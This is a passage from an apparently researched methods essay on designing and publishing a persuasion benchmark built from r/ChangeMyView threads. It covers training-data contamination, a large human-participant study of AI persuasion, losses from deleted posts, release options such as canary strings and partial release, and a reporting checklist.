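The older set can still replace the 2025 threads in the next difference-in-differences, with B as the model that has not seen it. Collecting a set every six months would therefore give the builder both new test items and a way to measure how exposure affects the previous ones. The builder would also be wise to collect more threads than the first test needs, while that is still possible.

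### Rewritten posts, private discussions and new participants

A builder who can't get enough new threads has other options.

| Test items | Could the model have memorized them? | Does anyone report a change in their own view? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads from after the model's release | No, if web search is off | Only in response to the original replies | Few threads, which soon age |
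| Rewritten old posts | Possibly the argument | No | The old deltas may no longer apply |
| Private discussions | Only if they leaked | Only if someone asked participants at the time | Outsiders can't check them |
| New posts from consenting participants | No | Yes | Cost |

Rewording an old post makes it harder for a model to recognize, but the winning argument usually still fits. Changing the substance can be more informative. In the car-horn thread, the builder could add a sentence in which the OP already knows that drivers use their hazard lights to apologize. A model that uses this detail would offer another argument. A model that suggests the hazard lights anyway may be repeating the old thread, or it may have missed the added sentence. Testing models from other families on the same edited posts would help distinguish between these two explanations.

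Such edits are suitable only for tests in which the model writes a reply. In a prediction test, the original outcome can't serve as the right answer, because nobody knows whether the OP would have awarded the same reply a delta if they had held a slightly different view.

Privately held threads protect against recall only if the discussion was private, since a model may have trained on the public original of a privately saved Reddit thread. A debating society or a university course could supply real discussions that were never online, with the participants' consent. The builder also has to send the text to the model, so it is worth getting the developer's agreement not to keep or train on it.

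Recruiting new participants is the strongest option. They write down views they actually hold, read a reply from a model or a person, and report whether their view has changed. The test then doesn't rely on old threads or on raters guessing how a stranger would react. The builder can also recruit the human persuaders and control whether they use AI.

### Persuasion measured without archived threads

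The largest recent example is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), first released in June 2026 and revised that November. It reports four experiments in which persuaders tried to convince 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. The people being persuaded had all consented to take part, but they weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

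In three of the experiments, each participant rated one of ten UK policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message, and rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary people, world-championship debaters and professional canvassers. They could not paste text into the chat or type while waiting for a reply, which kept AI-written text out of their messages.

AI moved opinions 6.0 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. A fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to canvassers.

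The models' training data surely included arguments about British politics, so this design doesn't rule out soft contamination. The models could not have memorized conversations that had not yet happened, though, or how a particular participant would respond. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that current models can persuade people than any score on archived threads. But they don't validate OpenAI's ChangeMyView percentiles, which come from a different task and, apart from GPT-4o's, from models that Hackenburg and colleagues did not test.

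The AI's messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it did no better than debaters who had received coaching. Much of its advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. This advantage may be smaller on a forum, where people have more time to write than in a live chat, but a ChangeMyView test should still limit the model's replies to about the length of the human ones.

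The other concerns how long persuasion lasts. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A delta records what an OP thinks during or shortly after the discussion, so even an uncontaminated ChangeMyView test would not show how much of the change lasts.

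Experiments like these cost far more than downloading threads. Participants received about £12 an hour and a typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes, so paying participants for 1,000 conversations would cost about £2,800. Survey questions, recruitment fees and human persuaders would add to that, and the canvassers earned £140 an hour. A smaller laboratory could use new participants for a few hundred conversations and recent threads for the rest, then check whether the models rank in the same order on both.

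The participants were also paid volunteers from an online survey platform, talking to strangers. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have chosen to defend a view they care about, so the effect may not be the same size for them.

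## Publishing a benchmark that others can repeat

Publishing the full text of a benchmark's threads lets any team run the same test on a new model years later. But it may breach Reddit's terms, keeps posts in circulation after their authors have deleted them, and makes the test items easier to collect as training data. The usual alternative is to publish only the post and comment IDs. Other teams then download whatever text is still on Reddit, which respects deletions but depends on continued API access.

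### Deleted posts in a published file

For *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, Reagle (2023) interviewed 30 Reddit users, most of whom had recently deleted a post on an advice forum. Ten deleted because they feared exposure, and nine because they had their answer. Most weren't worried about copies surviving elsewhere, as long as nobody could easily connect the post to their identity or their other activity. But only about 7% of the people Reagle contacted responded, and those who care most about privacy were probably the least likely to reply.

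Removing usernames is necessary, but it doesn't hide the author if anyone can find the post by searching for a sentence from it. Rewording the posts may not be enough either. Reagle traced the sources in 11 of 19 research reports that claimed to disguise their Reddit quotations.

Waiting before release helps more. Reagle followed new posts on three advice forums for 100 days and found that most deletions came within the first day or week. By day 40, users were deleting only a few posts a day, although after 90 days Reddit itself began removing some posts, apparently from deleted accounts. A builder who copies threads 14 days after the post could check them again after about 100 days and drop anything deleted or removed. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) similarly updated its records through the API in January 2026 and excluded deleted and removed posts.

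### How many items survive rehydration

No published study seems to have measured how many r/ChangeMyView posts disappear over several years. Elsewhere on Reddit, Reagle checked posts about five months old and found that their authors had deleted about 20% on technology forums, 32% on forums about mental health and addiction, and 48% on advice forums. *How do climate change skeptics engage with opposing views?* (2021) found only 8.3% of posts missing on a forum where most posts are links. The closest figure for r/ChangeMyView comes from the Zurich experiment, which lost 55% of its posts, mostly or entirely to deletion.

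Comments seem to last longer. *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) reports that, of 441,000 comments collected over three months in 2021, users deleted less than 1% after collection. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) reports 22,788 moderator removals among 4.2 million comments, or about 0.5%. The long-run figure could be higher, since 5.3% of comments in the Tan corpus were unusable, mainly because text was missing.

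Suppose a builder publishes identifiers for 1,000 test items, each with a post, a winning reply and a losing reply. If 20% of the posts and 5% of the replies disappear, and the losses are independent, the share of complete items is

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.722

| Posts lost | Complete items if 1% of replies are gone | Complete items if 5% of replies are gone |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3%, as on the climate forum | 899 | 828 |
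| 20%, as on technology forums | 784 | 722 |
| 48%, as on advice forums | 510 | 469 |
| 55%, as in the Zurich experiment | 441 | 406 |

If a benchmark of 1,000 items has independent losses of 20%, 5% and 5%, 722 items remain. Independence matters little here, since 700 would remain if no two losses fell on the same item and 800 if the losses overlapped completely. Telling a score of 85% from one of 80% takes about 900 items in each group, so the builder would have to publish about 1,250 to have enough left.

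A writing test that compares the model with five human replies per post would lose more items. Only 619 of its 1,000 would still have the post and all five replies.

Only the losing replies are easy to replace, because winning ones are rare. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) counted 38,165 winning replies among 3,690,687 comments on social and political posts, about one in 97. If the builder lists a few spare losing replies in a fixed order for each post, about 760 items remain usable instead of 722. Each team then has to report which spares it used.

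Losses should be smaller than in these examples if the builder chooses threads that have already survived for several months. On r/Advice, users had deleted 51.6% of the posts in Reagle's sample from March 2018 and 47.4% of those from March 2022, so the extra four years seem to have added few deletions. But *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) found that 10.8% of tweets were unavailable after ten days and about half after ten years.

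A whole forum can also disappear at once. Thakur (2024), in *An Anomaly in Reddit's Data*, requested comments by random identifier and found that the share of requests returning nothing rose from under 10% to about 35% for comments from around 2019 and 2020, probably because Reddit banned about 2,000 forums in 2020. r/ChangeMyView remained open, so the spike doesn't show how many of its comments are missing, but a similar closure would make every identifier in the benchmark useless.

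A rehydration program that only counts records would report complete success even when content is missing. According to *Caveat Emptor, Computational Social Science* (2018), Reddit returns a shortened record for a deleted item, with no error message. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) reports that only the identifier and the word "[removed]" remain when moderators remove a comment. The program therefore has to check the text of each record. The builder should also publish the links between replies, because the shortened record may not contain them. Bhargava and colleagues kept deleted comments as empty placeholders for the same reason.

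### Which items disappear

The surviving items may also differ from the lost ones. Vargo, Hopp and Masullo, in *Deciding to Delete Posts on Reddit*, analysed 1.09 million posts on Reddit's most active forums and found that users had deleted 23.8% of their posts. The odds of deletion were 6.76 times as high for posts that software scored 1 for attacks on people's identity as for posts it scored 0, but few posts score anywhere near 1. For a difference of 0.1, which is twice the standard deviation, the odds rise by about 21%, which would raise the deletion rate from 23.8% to about 27%.

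Vargo and colleagues also conclude that a post's votes have no meaningful effect on deletion, but the odds ratio they report, 1.00 per vote, is rounded too coarsely to show this. A true ratio of 0.995 would round to 1.00, yet over 100 votes it would cut the odds of deletion by 39%.

*The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023) found that the data still available from controversial datasets leaned towards one political side. If r/ChangeMyView posts disappeared in the same way, a benchmark re-downloaded from post IDs could test mostly arguments against one side's views.

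Rude replies probably disappear more often as well. *Thread With Caution* (2022) reports a small survey of r/ChangeMyView users in which 32 people regretted a comment that could seem uncivil. Nineteen of them had deleted the comment, moderators had removed another four, and the other nine were still up. If such comments rarely win deltas, the losing replies that remain after deletion will be stronger. That would make it harder for a model to beat a random human reply or to pick out the winner.

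A score can change only modestly even when some kinds of posts disappear more often than others. Suppose a model beats the human reply on 70% of 200 posts about heated topics and 85% of 800 other posts, for an overall score of 82%. If half of the heated posts and 15% of the others disappear, its score on the remaining 780 is 83%.

A one-point difference in score would still matter in a close comparison between an old model and a new one. The builder can prevent this problem by publishing each model's result on every item, next to the item's identifier. A later team can then recalculate the old model's score on the items that are still available and compare both models on the same threads, without anyone having to republish a deleted post.

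### Three cases compared

The Tan corpus, OpenAI's ChangeMyView test and a withheld set differ in what an outsider can rerun. With a withheld set, an independent host keeps the items and tests models on request.

| | Tan corpus | OpenAI's test | Withheld set with a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider get a score for a new model on the same items? | Yes | No | Yes, through the host |
| Can an outsider check how the human replies were chosen? | Yes | No | Only if the host publishes the rules or admits an auditor |
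| Who can search training data for the items? | Anyone with access to the data | OpenAI | The host, if the data is public |
| Do deleted posts remain in circulation? | Yes | Not through OpenAI's release | Only within the host's copy |
| Could later models train on the file? | Yes | OpenAI's could, unless it filters them out | Only if items leak |

The Tan corpus is the easiest to reuse, and researchers were still using it in 2026. Tan's tutorial includes code to download the files and predict which OPs will change their minds. The code gets an AUC of 0.531, close to the published 0.54, and Tan attributes the difference to simpler text processing. The code needs some repair today because it imports a part of the machine-learning library scikit-learn that newer versions no longer contain. But the tutorial lists the versions of Python, scikit-learn and several other packages, so a reader can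 recreate most of the old setup.

Webis-CMV-20 is also available in full. Its dataset record gives a version number and a checksum for each file. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so two teams with matching checksums know they have the same data.

OpenAI could make its result easier to check without releasing any threads. It could state the range of thread dates and the rule for choosing human replies, and report how many model and human replies each received each grade from 1 to 5. Those ten counts would let anyone calculate the persuasiveness percentile with either treatment of ties. Publishing a checksum of the test would also let OpenAI prove later that it hadn't changed the test between models.

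A withheld set offers the best balance for a test that compares several developers' models, but its posts can still leak. As with private discussions, testing a closed model requires sending the posts to its developer under an agreement not to keep or train on them. The host can run open models on its own computers. The host also has to keep operating, and outsiders have to trust it unless an auditor can inspect the items.

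### Canary strings, encryption and partial release

A canary string is a long random code that a builder puts in every file of a benchmark. Developers can filter out training documents that contain it, and a tester can later check whether a model reproduces it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, uses one, but OpenAI stated in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report that parts of BIG-bench had got into the training data by mistake. A canary works only if developers apply the filter and every copy of the file keeps the string.

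If a model can reproduce the string, it has almost certainly trained on text that contained it, which could be the benchmark or just a web page that quotes the string. If the model can't reproduce it, the tester learns very little.

Benchmark builders can encrypt their files without needing model developers to cooperate. They put the files in a password-protected archive and publish the password beside it, so people can open the archive but an ordinary crawler can't read it. There is little direct evidence on how well this works, and one person can undo it by uploading an unpacked copy.

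Both methods have a more basic weakness for archived threads, because the same posts are on Reddit and in the Pushshift files without any canary or password. For example, the Reddit text that volunteers found in the C4 corpus may have come from Reddit's own pages, and if so, encrypting a dataset would not have kept it out. These methods can protect only what the builder has added, such as the matched pairs, the raters' grades and newly written replies, though in a test with recruited participants the builder has added nearly everything.

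Researchers can withhold different parts of a dataset. Srinivasan and colleagues had the text of comments that moderators had removed but left it out of their public dataset. Koshy and colleagues dropped comment identifiers to protect the commenters. Without the identifiers, people are harder to trace, but nobody can later use them to check whether an author has deleted a comment.

*SURGE* (2026), a benchmark of social media reactions to events, publishes post identifiers and a program for fetching the text. Its maintainers recheck the posts for each new version, and anyone repeating an earlier result must use the version that produced it. According to the documentation, users fetch the text themselves, yet each version also stores it. If old versions contain the text, deleted posts stay available in them, but if they contain only identifiers, a later team may be unable to repeat the result.

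For a ChangeMyView benchmark, the most informative partial release would be a random half of the items. If a later model does clearly better on the published half, it has probably benefited from exposure to the published file, since the items were split by chance. Detecting a difference between scores of 85% and 80% would take about 900 items in each half. The comparison can't detect exposure through Reddit, because that affects both halves equally. The builder should also shuffle the published items, because the ordering test for contamination only works if their order is arbitrary.

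### A reporting list for reviewers

A reviewer can ask for the following, most of which fits on one page:

1. **Thread dates.** The first and last posting dates, and the age of each thread when the builder copied it.
2. **Source and permission.** The archive or API used, its version and download date, and what Reddit allowed.
3. **Model cutoffs.** The exact model versions, their stated training cutoffs and release dates, and whether web search was off.
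4. **Baseline replies.** Whether the human replies had won deltas, how the builder chose among them, their typical length and any check for AI-written text.
5. **Recall tests.** Which tests the builder ran, on how many items, with what controls and false-positive rate. "None" is an acceptable answer if the paper says so plainly.
6. **Old and new scores.** Separate results for threads from before and after each cutoff, with the number of threads and an interval for each, and the treatment of ties.
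7. **Release.** What others can get (text, identifiers, item-level results, code), the checksum, the date of the last deletion check, and who can run the test if the items are private.
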